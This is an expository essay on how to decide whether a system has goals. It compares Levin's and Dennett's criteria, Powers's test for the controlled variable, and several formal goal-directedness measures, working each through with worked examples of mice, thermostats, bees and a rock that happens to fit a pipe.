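An experimenter has to identify a system's goal before changing it. Levin looks for a state that the system reaches from different starting points and despite disturbances. To test a suspected target, the experimenter disturbs the system and sees whether it compensates. The experimenter then tries to change the target without rewiring the system, as one can change the set-point of a thermostat. Levin applies this test to growing tissue.

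William Powers, who began applying control theory to psychology around 1960, worked out the earlier steps in detail in a procedure he called the test for the controlled variable. The experimenter guesses what variable the system is holding steady, applies a disturbance that would move that variable if nothing were controlling it, and measures whether it moves. If it does, the guess was wrong, and the experimenter makes another guess and starts again, as *To Mix or Not To Mix* describes. If the system cancels the disturbance, the guess is probably right.

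Powers and colleagues illustrate the test with beavers. A slightly fanciful guess is that a beaver builds its dam to get rid of the noise of running water. Researchers tested this by playing the sound of rushing water through a loudspeaker near some beavers, and the beavers piled mud on the loudspeaker. Powers and colleagues conclude that beavers control the sound of rushing water, among other things, and keep it as close to zero as they can.

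The experiment shows that the sound matters, but the beaver might want a deep pond and take the noise as a sign of a leak. In that case, the loudspeaker gave it false information, like the lamp beside the thermostat's sensor. A silent leak would help test this. A beaver that cares only about noise should ignore the leak, while one that cares about the pond should repair it once the water level drops.

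In a computer demonstration by the same group, a ball on the screen drifts from side to side, changes shape and tilts, each independently of the others. The participant has a single slider that affects all three equally, and privately chooses one to hold steady for a minute, so there is a known right answer. The program almost always identifies the participant's choice. It can do so because the slider's movements cancel the disturbance to the chosen aspect, which therefore hardly varies and has little correlation with the slider, while the other two move with it. An observer who looked for the aspect that the slider seemed to affect most would pick the wrong one.

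Watching people's hands can be just as misleading. In another of the group's demonstrations, participants use a mouse to trace a rectangle with a dot. The program has altered the link between mouse and dot so that their hands move in a circle, but they don't notice. *Control blindness* (2017), which is about why people misjudge the intentions of others, gives a more everyday example. Someone turning a shower handle is trying to control the water temperature, and will put the handle wherever it needs to be.

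Powers's equations also show how resisting a disturbance relates to having a target that someone could change. Take the house from earlier, where the room's temperature is T = O + 5H, with O the outdoor temperature and H the heating in kilowatts. Instead of an on-off thermostat, give it a controller that supplies more heat the further the room is below the set-point r:

H = k(r − T).

Here k is the number of kilowatts supplied for each degree of error. Substituting this into the first equation and solving for T gives

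T = [G / (1 + G)] r + [1 / (1 + G)] O, where G = 5k.

G is the loop gain, which measures how strongly the loop corrects an error. If k is 1.8, G is 9. With the dial at 20, the room is at 18 degrees when it's 0 outside and at 19 when it's 10 outside. Without control, a 10-degree rise outdoors would warm the room by 10 degrees, so the loop cancels nine-tenths of the disturbance. Turning the dial down by 3 degrees cools the room by 2.7 degrees, nine-tenths of the change in the setting. With a gain of 99, both fractions would be 99%.

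Both fractions equal G / (1 + G), so in a loop of this kind, the better a system resists disturbances, the more closely it follows a change to its set-point. An experimenter who has only disturbed a system can therefore estimate how closely it would follow such a change before finding the set-point. This partly quantifies Levin's test, but it measures the system's control over a variable. Levin's ratio concerns the experimenter's control over the system, which depends on how hard the set-point is to find and reach.

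Jones, Grice and Abramson (2025), in *Living Control Systems*, applied Powers's approach to honey bees. They trained 14 bees to fly to a dish of sugar water, then used a fan to blow a wind of 3.6 metres a second across it from different directions. Each bee was due to make three visits with the fan off and nine with it on. Thirteen landed and fed every time. The other landed on its three visits without wind, but never once the fan was on. The bees varied their routes and were often blown back before trying again, but came to favour flying straight into the wind.

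The result fits the idea that the bees were trying to reach the food, and a fixed sequence of wing movements is unlikely to have got them there. But because the sugar sat on an orange dot and the dish stayed in the same place, the bees could have been heading for either the dot or the place where they had fed before. Moving the dot between visits would help to distinguish these possibilities.

Changing the target is the most important step for Levin. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, thought it unlike anything engineers do with machines. Engineers give a machine a dial so that users can set its target. In an organism, he wrote, internal processes set the reference signal (his term for the set-point), and nobody can access it from outside. Observers can only infer it from the state in which the organism prefers to keep its inputs.

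Powers also described a way around this. In some experiments, the subject's task is to keep a cursor on a mark. If the subject keeps it somewhere else, the experimenter can only stop and persuade them to aim for the mark. On Levin's axis, persuasion is the tool that works on human beings. It doesn't work on tissue, so Levin needs another way to change a tissue's set-point, and his lab's flatworm experiments are an attempt to find one.

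A system that passes every step may still not meet the intervention criterion. The thermostat is one example, because the engineer's model already includes the dial. The steps show that there is a target, but Levin's criterion also requires comparing people who use a goal-level model with people who use the best rival model, on the same task and with similar resources.

### The engineer's skill

If we judge a system's agency by how well people can control it, we seem to be measuring their skill as much as anything in the system. Someone who has never trained an animal might spend a week with the pigeon and fail to teach it anything, which would reflect the trainer's inexperience more than the pigeon's abilities.

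Levin holds that a level of cognition is a property of the interactions an observer can have with a system, and that different observers may rightly arrive at different levels. He writes in the Levin Lab's FAQ that anyone who estimates a system's intelligence is in effect taking an IQ test themselves. In the 2022 paper, he adds that these estimates can be revised as new data and concepts come in.

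Dennett thought it intolerable for a system's having goals to depend on who is observing it. Levin seems willing to accept this, but he also warns repeatedly against underestimating a system, and it's hard to see how an estimate could be too low if each observer's estimate is right for that observer. He probably means that a more skilful observer would reach a higher one. If so, failing to control a system is only weak evidence that it lacks goals, because someone else may later succeed. Success is stronger evidence that it has them, provided that a rival model wouldn't have worked as well.

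This still leaves open what counts as more skilful. One engineer might be better at finding out what pigeons want and how they learn. Another might be so good at wiring up neurons that training would be a waste of time. The first would ascribe more agency to pigeons than we do, and the second less. Dennett's Martians raised the same difficulty for prediction, and Levin could adapt Dennett's reply by saying that the pigeon would still learn from rewards even if nobody needed to train it. But then it is right to ascribe goals to the pigeon because training works, and we would compare the effort of training and rewiring only to decide when to train it.

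Whether it helps to treat a system as having goals can depend on the task as well as on the observer. Levin, in *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, advises against hiring an orthopaedic surgeon who doesn't think your body works like a machine, or a psychotherapist who thinks it does. In the FAQ, he defines a system's level of cognition as the highest one that it helps to ascribe, and then equates this with the level of the most efficient model. These two definitions can give different answers for the same patient. The most efficient model for setting a broken leg treats the leg as a mechanism, but the highest level that it helps to ascribe to the patient, across everything anyone might want to do, includes reasons and plans. The first definition seems better, because having a broken leg doesn't make someone less of an agent.

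Being hard to control doesn't make someone less of an agent. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* (2025) summarises Levin's axis as how much effort it takes to get a system to behave in a particular way, with more persuadable systems having more agency. Taken literally, that would rank an obedient dog above a stubborn person. Levin himself places systems on the axis by which kind of tool works best on them, and argument may be the best tool for a stubborn person even when it usually fails. He adds that at the human end of the axis, control is replaced by a relationship in which the other mind can change yours.

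## What Levin and Dennett wrote together

In 2020, Levin and Dennett, who both worked at Tufts University, published *Cognition all the way down* in the online magazine Aeon. They argue that biologists have become too careful about ascribing purposes. Biologists readily say that some mechanism copies DNA or attacks an antigen, but they insist that antibodies aren't really seeking anything and that cells aren't really working out where they are. They keep words like "seeking" for teaching and for lay readers.

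Levin and Dennett call this caution commendable, but they think it now keeps biologists from exploring their most promising hypotheses, much as behaviourism once kept psychologists from explaining people's actions by their hopes and plans. They quote the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser's question to Skinner, "You think we shouldn't anthropomorphise people?" They suggest that biologists catch up with engineers, who have worked with goal-directed mechanisms since the 1940s without any mysticism.

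### Goals without understanding

Levin and Dennett place agents on a continuum according to the scale of their goals. They reject the idea that human beings have real goals while everything else has only "as if" ones. A single cell's goals are roughly the size of one cell, while tissues, brains and anthills can remember and pursue bigger ones. Mind Matters' *Are Our Minds Just an Extension of the Minds of Our Cells?* (2020), a hostile commentary, quotes the passage proposing the continuum.

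Neither criterion measures scale. A float valve that keeps a ten-kilometre reservoir at a constant level works towards something far bigger than a cell does, but anyone can see how the valve works, and nobody needs to ascribe a goal to it. Levin and Dennett also mention memory and anticipation, which would count against the valve, but those are abilities of the agent, not measures of how much anyone gains by ascribing goals to it.

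On Levin and Dennett's account, cells can have goals without understanding them. *Why Imagining "Cognition All the Way Down" Does Nothing to Explain Morphogenesis* (2022) quotes their statement that agents "need not be conscious, need not understand, need not have minds". Agents do need a structure that lets them use information to perform tasks, beginning with keeping themselves alive. Dennett had for some years called this "competence without comprehension".

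Levin and Dennett imagine a model car that arrives as hundreds of unlabelled parts to show how much can happen without comprehension. The buyer tips the parts into a kettle, heats the water and stirs, and the parts join up into a working car. Mind Matters objects that people had to make the parts. The fantasy is also a poor illustration of goals, because the parts come together through random jostling and a mechanism-level model of which tab fits which slot would cover everything they do. It would illustrate goals better if the buyer could bend a tab or hide a bolt and the parts still found another way to finish the car.

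The 2022 blog post also complains that these agents aren't really agents. This objection has less force because Levin and Dennett didn't set out to show that cells think, and their subtitle already describes the agendas of cells as possibly "unthinking ones". A reader commenting on *The beginnings of purpose* (2020), another blog post about the essay, made the more useful complaint that Levin and Dennett don't define "goal". We therefore have to infer from their reasons what they think would justify ascribing a goal.

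### Prediction, control and better experiments

Some of Levin and Dennett's reasons concern prediction. They use the example of a ball and a mouse on a hill to show that we can't use Newton's laws to predict what the mouse will do. Levin returned to this example later.

Other reasons concern control. In *Time to treat cells as agents with agendas* (2020), a short digest of the essay, Levin and Dennett warn that bioengineers who ignore what cells can already do will try and fail to micromanage them into working organs, and won't know which genes to edit when making organs for transplant.

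Levin and Dennett also appeal to the progress of research. They write that thinking of an organism's parts as agents is "risky, but the payoff in insight can be large".

Levin and Dennett don't distinguish prediction from control in the sentence where the difference matters most. They write that teleophobia holds back "the ability to predict and control complex systems" because it prevents people from discovering "their most efficient internal controls or pressure points". This explains poor control well but does little to explain poor prediction, since astronomers predict eclipses years ahead without knowing any way to move the Moon. The mouse example, by contrast, shows that we need to know the mouse's goals to predict what it will do, but not that knowing them gives us a new way to change what it does. Dennett could agree to the sentence about teleophobia with prediction in mind and Levin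 with control in mind, which may be part of why they could write it together.

The appeal to better experiments is weaker support for the claim that cells have goals. Levin and Dennett report that biologists already find it fruitful to think of cells *as if* they were agents. A biologist could accept every benefit they list and still put "want" in quotation marks, and the blogger who wrote *The beginnings of purpose* couldn't see that this disclaimer does any harm. Levin and Dennett think it does, because scientists who don't take an idea seriously won't test it. They may well be right about that, but scientists could behave this way even if cells had no goals.

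The disagreement has continued. In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) accept that explanations in terms of goals can be shorter, take less computation and help researchers pose hypotheses, but warn that such explanations may leave things out. *Mind Everywhere* (2026) defends goal-based explanations more strongly. It agrees that ideas such as goal and purpose help biologists form hypotheses and design experiments, and adds that accounts of goal-directedness without mental concepts cannot adequately explain some results from tissues linked by bioelectric networks. If that is correct, goals not only prompt the experiments but are also part of the explanation of their results.

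### Tricking a system into a mistake

In *Cognition all the way down*, the writer Melanie Challenger interviewed both men and asked them what agency looks like in a cell. Dennett answered that scientists learn a great deal by putting a system under strain until it makes a mistake. A stone can't make mistakes, because it doesn't use information. If nothing anyone did could make a system go wrong, we would be baffled about how it worked. He therefore advised researchers to look for ways to trick a system, ideally by giving it a false belief that it can't correct, and then watch what it does.

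Suppose we can't open a robot vacuum cleaner and want to know how it gets back to its charging dock. Normally it just gets there. We move the dock a metre to the left while the robot is out, and it drives to the old spot. It seems to have a false belief about where the dock is, so it is probably relying on a stored record rather than a signal from the dock. We can trick it again to find out how it keeps that record. When it is 5 metres from the dock, we swap its wheels for ones 10% larger. If it then drives 5.5 metres, it is probably measuring distance by counting wheel turns. We thought of both tricks by asking what the robot wants and what information it has, and we learned something about the mechanism from the size of its mistake.

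Dennett judges success by prediction, even though moving the dock and swapping the wheels are both interventions. He called the method "behaviourism on steroids", because researchers still look at behaviour, but they anticipate it by ascribing information to the system. Researchers can learn as much from a trick that fails as from one that works. If the robot had driven straight to the moved dock, they would have learned that it can sense where the dock is, but someone trying to make it park in the old spot would have failed.

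The method does not strictly require anyone to intervene. If a child knocked the dock a metre to the left, we could learn the same thing by watching. Moving the dock ourselves is usually better, because we can choose which belief to make false and leave everything else alone. The child may also have unplugged the dock, and then the robot may have gone to the old spot only because the dock had stopped sending its signal.

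A system's information belongs in a goal-level model only if that information is sometimes false. While the robot's information is true, "it drives to the dock" and "it drives to where it takes the dock to be" give the same forecasts, and the first is shorter. Following Dennett's advice, we therefore still judge a goal-level model by how well it predicts, but we also test it in situations that somebody has produced on purpose.

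Levin told Challenger that much of his laboratory's work in regenerative medicine also consists of tricking the system. He wants to get cells to do things they otherwise wouldn't by manipulating the information they have, without micromanaging their smallest parts. Dennett values the induced mistake for what it reveals about the system, while Levin values it as a treatment. For example, a patient would benefit if doctors could trick the patient's cells into regrowing an arm.

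Levin also spoke of changing the cells' "intention", as though that were the same as changing their information. With a thermostat, these are separate interventions. Turning the dial changes the target, while putting a lamp beside the sensor gives the thermostat false information, though both can leave the room at the same temperature. Dennett's method could help tell them apart, because a system with false information may correct itself when it gets better information, while a system with a new target has no error to correct.

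### After the mechanism is known

"In the end, we want to get to mechanism," Dennett said in the interview. Asking what a system knows gives researchers a preliminary picture of the mechanism, and he expected them to fill in the details. His earlier work called this a loan of intelligence, because the scientist assumes intelligence in the system and must later explain it by mechanism.

Levin expects goal-level models to remain useful for longer. He compared biology with the physics of gases, where researchers stopped trying to track every particle and found laws about pressure and volume that they would otherwise have missed. Physicists kept using pressure after they understood molecules. The comparison supports working above the level of molecules, but not necessarily at the level of goals. He also said that his laboratory can get flatworms to grow two heads without knowing how to make a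 two-headed worm, because the cells know how.

Levin and Dennett differ here in emphasis. Levin told Challenger that he wants to see which mechanisms take measurements and store memories, and Levin and Watson (2025), in *Machines All the Way Up and Cognition All the Way Down*, accept that biochemical, biophysical and bioelectrical events implement even the abilities of cells that seem least like a machine's. Dennett said that nobody will understand a machine with trillions of moving parts by studying one part at a time. His story about the Martians also commits him to the view that the patterns would remain after someone had worked out all the physics.

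The difference shows if we imagine having the robot's code and understanding every line. By Dennett's account, we would no longer need to think about what the robot believes as a research tool, though doing so may still be the quickest way to guess where it will go. Levin would ask what we should do if we wanted the robot to park in another room. Even the engineer who wrote the code would probably just move the dock and let the robot discover the change. But the engineer could have got that idea from the code, so the goal-level model would no longer add anything new.

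### How much better than blind search?

In the interview Levin also explained why he ascribes a goal to the cells of a tadpole's face. When his laboratory scrambled the positions of the eyes and nostrils, the tadpoles still became largely normal frogs. He said the cells have a goal because they reach the same result despite such disturbances. He based this on how well the cells perform, without referring to anyone who predicts or engineers their behavior.

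Chis-Ciure and Levin, in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (2025), turn a similar idea into a number. They start from the psychologist William James's definition of intelligence as having a fixed goal and variable means of achieving it. They then describe the system's task as a "problem space",

P = ⟨S, O, C, E, H⟩.

S is the set of states the system can be in, some of which are goal states. O is the set of moves between states, each with a cost. C lists the moves that are physically impossible, E scores how good each state is for the system, and H is how many steps ahead the system looks. Their measure of search efficiency is

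K = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent).

Here τ_agent is the average amount of resources the system uses to reach a goal state, and τ_blind is the average for a walker that chooses at random among the same possible moves. A system that does no better than chance has a K of 0, and each additional point of K represents a tenfold increase in efficiency.

Their simpler example is *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that crawls towards food by following a chemical signal. The food is 100 micrometres away, about ten cell lengths. An amoeba that wanders at random spreads out at a rate, D, of 30 to 40 square micrometres a minute, and Chis-Ciure and Levin estimate its search time as the distance squared divided by D. That gives 250 to 333 minutes, or 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. They estimate that an amoeba following the signal takes about 100 seconds. The ratio of the two times is 150 to 200, so K is between 2.18 and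 2.30.

The figure of 100 seconds looks too short. It would require the amoeba to crawl at 60 micrometres a minute, but Chis-Ciure and Levin also report that it pushes out an extension about 3 micrometres long roughly every 15 seconds. If each extension carried the cell forward by its full length, it would travel 12 micrometres a minute and take 500 seconds. The ratio would then be 30 to 40, and K about 1.5 or 1.6. The amoeba would still do much better than chance, so their main point holds.

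The choice of blind walker can matter far more. Chis-Ciure and Levin also consider flatworms that lose their heads in a barium solution and grow new ones that can tolerate it. About 2,700 genes change their activity, and the calculation assumes that the worm has to find the right combination of ten, out of about 5.6 × 10²⁷ possibilities. With 100,000 stem cells each trying one combination every 30 hours, a blind search through them all would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. The worms take 37 days, which gives a K of about 21. If the right combination had only five genes, K would be about 8.6, though the worms would still grow the same heads in 37 days. Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that K is "only as good as the null model", meaning the blind walker, and consider it a virtue that K makes researchers state their assumptions.

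K amounts to a third criterion, because it compares the system with a blind walker, whereas Dennett and Levin's earlier criteria compare a goal-level model with its rivals. Biologists could time amoebas and calculate K very precisely, yet still not know which way one would turn if the signal came from two sides, or how to send it somewhere else. The list of moves and constraints in a problem space may suggest things for an experimenter to change, but the value of K doesn't. Biologists also have to decide which states are the goal states before they can calculate K.

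That last requirement makes it easy to give a high score to something that isn't searching. A ball that bounces down a staircase one step at a time takes 100 moves to get down 100 steps. A blind walker who starts at the top and goes up or down a step at random takes 10,000 moves on average (100²). If we call the bottom of the stairs the goal, the ball's K is 2, close to the amoeba's. Chis-Ciure and Levin could reply that the walker must face the same constraints as the system. A ball can't bounce back up the stairs by itself, so the walker can't climb them either, and K falls to 0. This works for the ball because we know which moves are impossible for it. If nobody has studied a tissue before, it may be very hard to tell whether its cells are unable to make a move or just don't make it.

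Chis-Ciure and Levin think that such large gains over chance give preliminary reasons to count even simple organisms as cognitive, and that measurable search efficiency is the best place to look for the mark of the cognitive. But they say the ultimate test for extending cognitive words to a new domain is how much those words help with "prediction, control, and fecundity" in driving new discoveries, so K alone doesn't settle the question. They don't rank the three criteria. They also describe such judgements as relative to the observer and consistent with Dennett's intentional stance, although Dennett had insisted that how well the stance works is an objective fact.

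## Two formal tests applied to the same mouse

Chis-Ciure and Levin's K measures how efficiently a system reaches a goal, but Dennett's criterion needs a measure of how well the goal predicts what the system does. Computer scientists have proposed at least two such measures. Some of the same people have also proposed a test by intervention, based on whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects. A mouse looking for cheese is simple enough for us to work through all of these by hand.

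### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, describe a system in two ways and ask which description fits its behaviour better. A device description is a rule that gives an output for each input. An agent description gives a goal, from which the observer works out the best action. The agent description is a goal-level model, while the device description is a minimal mechanism-level model, because it gives rules but doesn't describe the system's parts.

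Before watching the system, the observer considers "agent" and "device" equally likely. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device).

M_agent is the probability of the observed behaviour under the agent descriptions, and M_device is its probability under the device descriptions. Each is an average over many descriptions, because the observer doesn't know which goal or rule is right. Orseau and colleagues also allow for mistakes by assuming that an agent takes the best action with some fixed probability. The observer starts out treating every value of that probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

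Suppose a mouse starts between two squares and sees cheese in one of them. It goes to the cheese in all ten trials, five with the cheese on each side. The agent description has one unknown to estimate from these trials, which is how often the mouse makes the best move. By Orseau and colleagues' formulas, the ten choices have a probability of 1/11 under this description. The device description has two unknowns, which are what the mouse does when the cheese is on the left and what it does when the cheese is on the right. Under this description, each set of five choices has a probability of 1/6, so all ten have a probability of 1/36. The probability that the mouse is an agent is therefore (1/11) / (1/11 + 1/36), or 77%. If the mouse had gone the wrong way once on each side, the probability would be 65%.

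This observer considered only one goal. With four equally weighted candidate goals, three of which predicted the mouse badly, the 77% would drop to 45%. After 100 faultless trials it would be 87%. A goal's probability also rises more when the goal covers more situations, because the device's rule needs a separate entry for each one.

For their own tests, Orseau and colleagues steered a triangle along various paths in a gridworld, a small simulated maze of squares. The candidate goals were four coloured balloons. A device's rule could depend on what was in the square ahead and on the triangle's last move, giving 24 situations and about 3 × 10¹⁴ possible rules. The figures below are the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each kind of description gave to the whole path, so lower is better.

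| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Towards one balloon, then off to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| At random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

On the straight path, the agent descriptions made the triangle's moves about 940 times as probable as the device descriptions did. The clumsy path is even stronger evidence of an agent, since a longer journey offers more chances for predictions based on a goal to beat those based on a rule. To account for the change of direction, the agent descriptions needed the extra assumption that agents occasionally switch goals. Without it, they scored 92.1, worse than the device descriptions.

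For the random path, the formula gave a 92% probability of a device. But giving each of the four possible moves a probability of 1/4 would have scored 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, and beaten both the device and agent descriptions. The formula only compares the two descriptions, so it can favor one even when both predict poorly. In another test, the triangle turned whenever it met a wall, and the formula gave a probability close to 100% that it was a device. Orseau and colleagues admit that one might be tempted to say the triangle wanted to avoid walls, but the test couldn't have favored that interpretation because avoiding walls wasn't among the four candidate goals.

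To compare descriptions more generally, Orseau and colleagues suggest halving a description's weight for each extra bit of length, which is close to Dennett's idea that a real pattern has a description shorter than the data. This leads to a problem similar to the one with his Martians, because anyone can turn an agent description into a device description by adding a program that works out the best action for any goal. That program has a fixed length, so the agent description's advantage can never exceed a fixed amount, however long the observer watches. Describing something by its goal mostly saves calculation, which this weighting doesn't count.

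Orseau and colleagues therefore also consider penalizing computing time. But if agents' planning is exempt from the penalty, everything may look like an agent, so they suggest a handicap that counts each bit of a goal's description twice. Getting a number from this method requires first deciding how much effort a gain in accuracy justifies, which Dennett left open. Xu and Rivera (2024) point out in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* that Orseau and colleagues tried the method only in small gridworlds.

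### Scoring the mouse against chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues also try to formalise Dennett's criterion in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), but they compare the goal with chance instead of with a device. They call their score maximum entropy goal-directedness because of how they turn a goal into a prediction. Entropy is a measure of randomness.

"It wants the cheese" doesn't tell us how reliably the mouse will get it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success the mouse could have. For each level, they predict that it behaves as randomly as it can while still succeeding that often, so that they assume nothing about it beyond its goal and its competence. When there is one decision to make, this gives each action d in situation s the probability

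P(d | s) = exp(β U(d, s)) / Σ exp(β U(d′, s)).

U is how much the action is worth, given the goal, and the sum runs over all the available actions d′. The number β represents competence. At 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it makes the best move more and more reliably. The score uses whichever β predicts the real mouse best:

score = average of [ln P(action taken) − ln(1 / number of actions)].

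Take a mouse that sees the cheese and heads for it with probability 0.8. Count getting the cheese as +1 and missing it as −1. The model mouse heads for the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β), which equals 0.8 when β is ln 2. The average log-probability of the real mouse's moves is then

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.

A coin toss would give ln ½ = −0.69, so the score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the model predicts every move with certainty, so the average log-probability is 0 and the score is 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions.

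MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal over pure chance. If the 0.8 mouse goes to the cheese in eight out of ten trials, those ten moves are about 7 times as likely from an equally competent mouse that wants cheese as from one that moves at random. For the perfect mouse, the ratio after ten trials is 1,024.

A mouse that *avoided* the cheese 80% of the time would also score 0.19, with a negative β. MacDermott and colleagues say they could give such mice negative scores, but they keep the simpler version. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that we can describe any system as not caring what happens. MacDermott and colleagues' score handles this case well, because indifference predicts the system's actions no better than chance and so scores 0.

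MacDermott and colleagues also scored programs that had to cross a grid of 4 by 10 squares beside a cliff, in a wind that sometimes blew them towards it. When the goal was a single square, a program that played perfectly scored 37.8. When any of three squares would do, it scored 16.8, because more ways of playing would succeed and success was weaker evidence of aiming. (With four squares the score rose slightly, to 18.9.)

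They then had a neural network search for the goal that best predicted the program's behaviour. The resulting scores stayed between 32 and 36 regardless of the number of goal squares. The program always headed for the nearest ones, so the goal of reaching those particular squares predicted its behaviour better than the goal it had actually optimised. The goal that best predicts a system's behaviour may therefore differ from the one it was built to pursue, even when the system plays perfectly and its designers know exactly what it is for.

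The score can't always distinguish an end from a means either. Suppose the cheese never moves, and the mouse can affect whether it eats only through the square it reaches. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the mouse then scores at least as high for wanting to reach particular squares as for wanting to eat.

### When there is nothing to aim at

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) test the definition on some odd cases. If there is no cheese, all strategies are equally good, so a mouse that wanders at random is doing as well as it can. The same is true of a stone that craves cheese but can't move, and of a mouse that will fall into a black hole whichever way it turns. Rajcic and Søgaard worry that random behaviour would then count as pursuing a goal.

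In fact all of these score 0. If every action is worth the same, the formula gives each the same probability whatever β is, so the goal predicts no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard know that MacDermott and colleagues have a proof about goals a system can't affect, but reply that 0 is then the highest score available, so every behaviour is equally directed at the missing cheese. This seems to misread the score, which measures evidence and is 0 when there is none.

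Their other objections are harder to answer. It may take one experiment to find out whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and another to find out whether it would still go for cheese that it could only eat later. If two mice race for the same cheese, each has to guess what the other will do while the other is guessing too, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

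Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that goal-directedness scores measure only how well a formal model fits a system. Dennett could accept that the scores measure only fit without accepting that objective measurement is impossible, since he thought the fit itself was an objective fact.

They think a different kind of measure, one that accounts for ability, might avoid the odd cases. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares an agent's performance with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully. A score of 1 means full use and 0 means no better than random. An agent that is bad at measuring blocks may build a poor tower and still score 1. The score is useful for measuring how fully a system applies its abilities to a task somebody has set it. But it takes the goal as given, so it doesn't test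 whether we were right to ascribe one.

### Moving the cheese

The mouse's scores so far depend on what it does in one set of circumstances. Kenton and colleagues instead define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions influenced the world in a different way.

Their mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right without seeing the cheese. The floor is icy, so with probability 0.25 it slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese if it keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left:

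0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

Choosing right works 70% of the time and choosing left 30%, so a mouse that wants cheese should choose right. The experimenter then changes the 0.9 to 0.1 and gives the mouse enough trials to learn about the change. Left now works 70% of the time and right 30%. If the mouse switches to left, it is an agent. If it keeps choosing right, it isn't, even though a mouse that always turns right would have looked just like an agent before the change.

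On MacDermott and colleagues' score, however, a mouse that always chose right would get 0.69 at the original odds, and one that chose right 80% of the time would get 0.19, the same as when the mouse could see the cheese. Slipping on the ice doesn't change the score, which depends on how predictable the choice is, not on how often the mouse eats.

The experimenter has to pick the change carefully. If the experimenter lowered the 0.9 to 0.6, right would still be the better choice, at 55% to 45%, so a rational mouse would stay with it. It would also stay if the experimenter changed the 0.9 to 0.1 and made the ice so bad that the mouse slipped three times in four, because choosing right would still work 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 70% of the time. A mouse that doesn't switch when it should may not know about the change, so its failure counts against it only if it had a fair chance to find out.

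### Finding the decisions and the goals

Kenton and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure by pairing every ordinary variable with a mechanism variable. An ordinary variable records what happened in one trial, such as which way the mouse chose, where it ended up or whether it ate. The mechanism variable records the rule behind it, such as the mouse's policy, its chance of slipping or the odds on where the cheese is. Shoving the mouse into the left square in one trial changes an ordinary variable and gives the mouse no reason to change its policy. Permanently sanding the floor changes a mechanism variable, and the mouse can learn from it.

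The experimenter holds everything fixed except two variables, changes one, and sees whether the other responds. Doing this for every pair produces a map of which variables respond to which. The mouse's policy responds to the ice and to the odds on the cheese, but the ice doesn't respond to the policy.

The next step is to separate ends from means. If the experimenter starts handing out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse no longer has any reason to care about the ice, and its policy stops responding to the ice. So the mouse cared about where it ended up only as a means of eating. Eating isn't a means to anything else in the model, because nothing comes after it.

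The experimenter also checks that the mouse responds *because of* the effects of its choice. If someone now carries the mouse to a random square whatever it chooses, its choice has no effect, so its policy should stop responding to the odds on the cheese. If the policy still responded, something other than the effects of the choice would be driving it. The algorithm labels a variable a decision if its policy passes these checks, and labels a variable a goal if that policy responds to it for its own sake. Here it finds one decision, left or right, and one goal, eating.

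Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm gives the right answer under certain assumptions. Agents must choose the best policy available after every change and break ties consistently. Experimenters must be able to change any mechanism in the model in any way. Real mice and laboratories are far from meeting these assumptions.

The method can still help someone think about a system they can't fully test. Kenton and colleagues discuss a program that recommends things to read and may change its readers' opinions as a side effect. The influence is goal-directed if the program would recommend different things were readers' opinions to change in a different way, and incidental if its recommendations would stay the same. A record of readers' clicks alone wouldn't settle which it is.

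### Verdicts on a rock, a thermostat and a trained policy

Kenton and colleagues illustrate their definition with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, a thermostat, and a policy that a program has learned and can no longer change. The table compares their verdicts with those of the predictive methods. MacDermott and colleagues don't discuss rocks or thermostats, so those scores come from applying their definition.

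| System | Orseau and colleagues | MacDermott and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock that happens to fit a pipe | Anything from a tie to "agent", depending on which device descriptions the observer allows | 0.69, the maximum, if the rock has two possible positions | Not an agent |
| Thermostat | Borderline | 0.69 with a heater, 0 over heaters and coolers together | Not an agent |
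| Thermostat with its designers | Agent, over heaters and coolers together | 0.69 over heaters and coolers together | Agent |
| Trained policy that no longer learns | Agent, if the goal is much simpler to state than the workings | High, if it does well at its task | Not an agent in general |

The rock stops the water almost perfectly, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent. Its score under MacDermott and colleagues' measure depends on which options we say it has. If we say that the rock could be in the pipe or out of it, it always takes the better option and scores as high as a perfect mouse. If we say that it has only one option, it scores 0.

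Kenton and colleagues suspect that Orseau and colleagues' method could also mistake the rock for an agent. They are right, but the result depends on which descriptions are compared. If the observer records only where the rock is, the agent and device descriptions do equally well. Suppose the observer also records whether it is raining, and the device's rule needs separate entries for wet and dry days. With five days of each, the calculation is the same as for the mouse and gives the rock a 77% probability of being an agent. That falls to about 60% if "it stays put whatever the weather" gets half the weight among the device descriptions. Orseau and colleagues have a stronger case with a falling stone, because Newton's laws explain its parabolic path and "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't.

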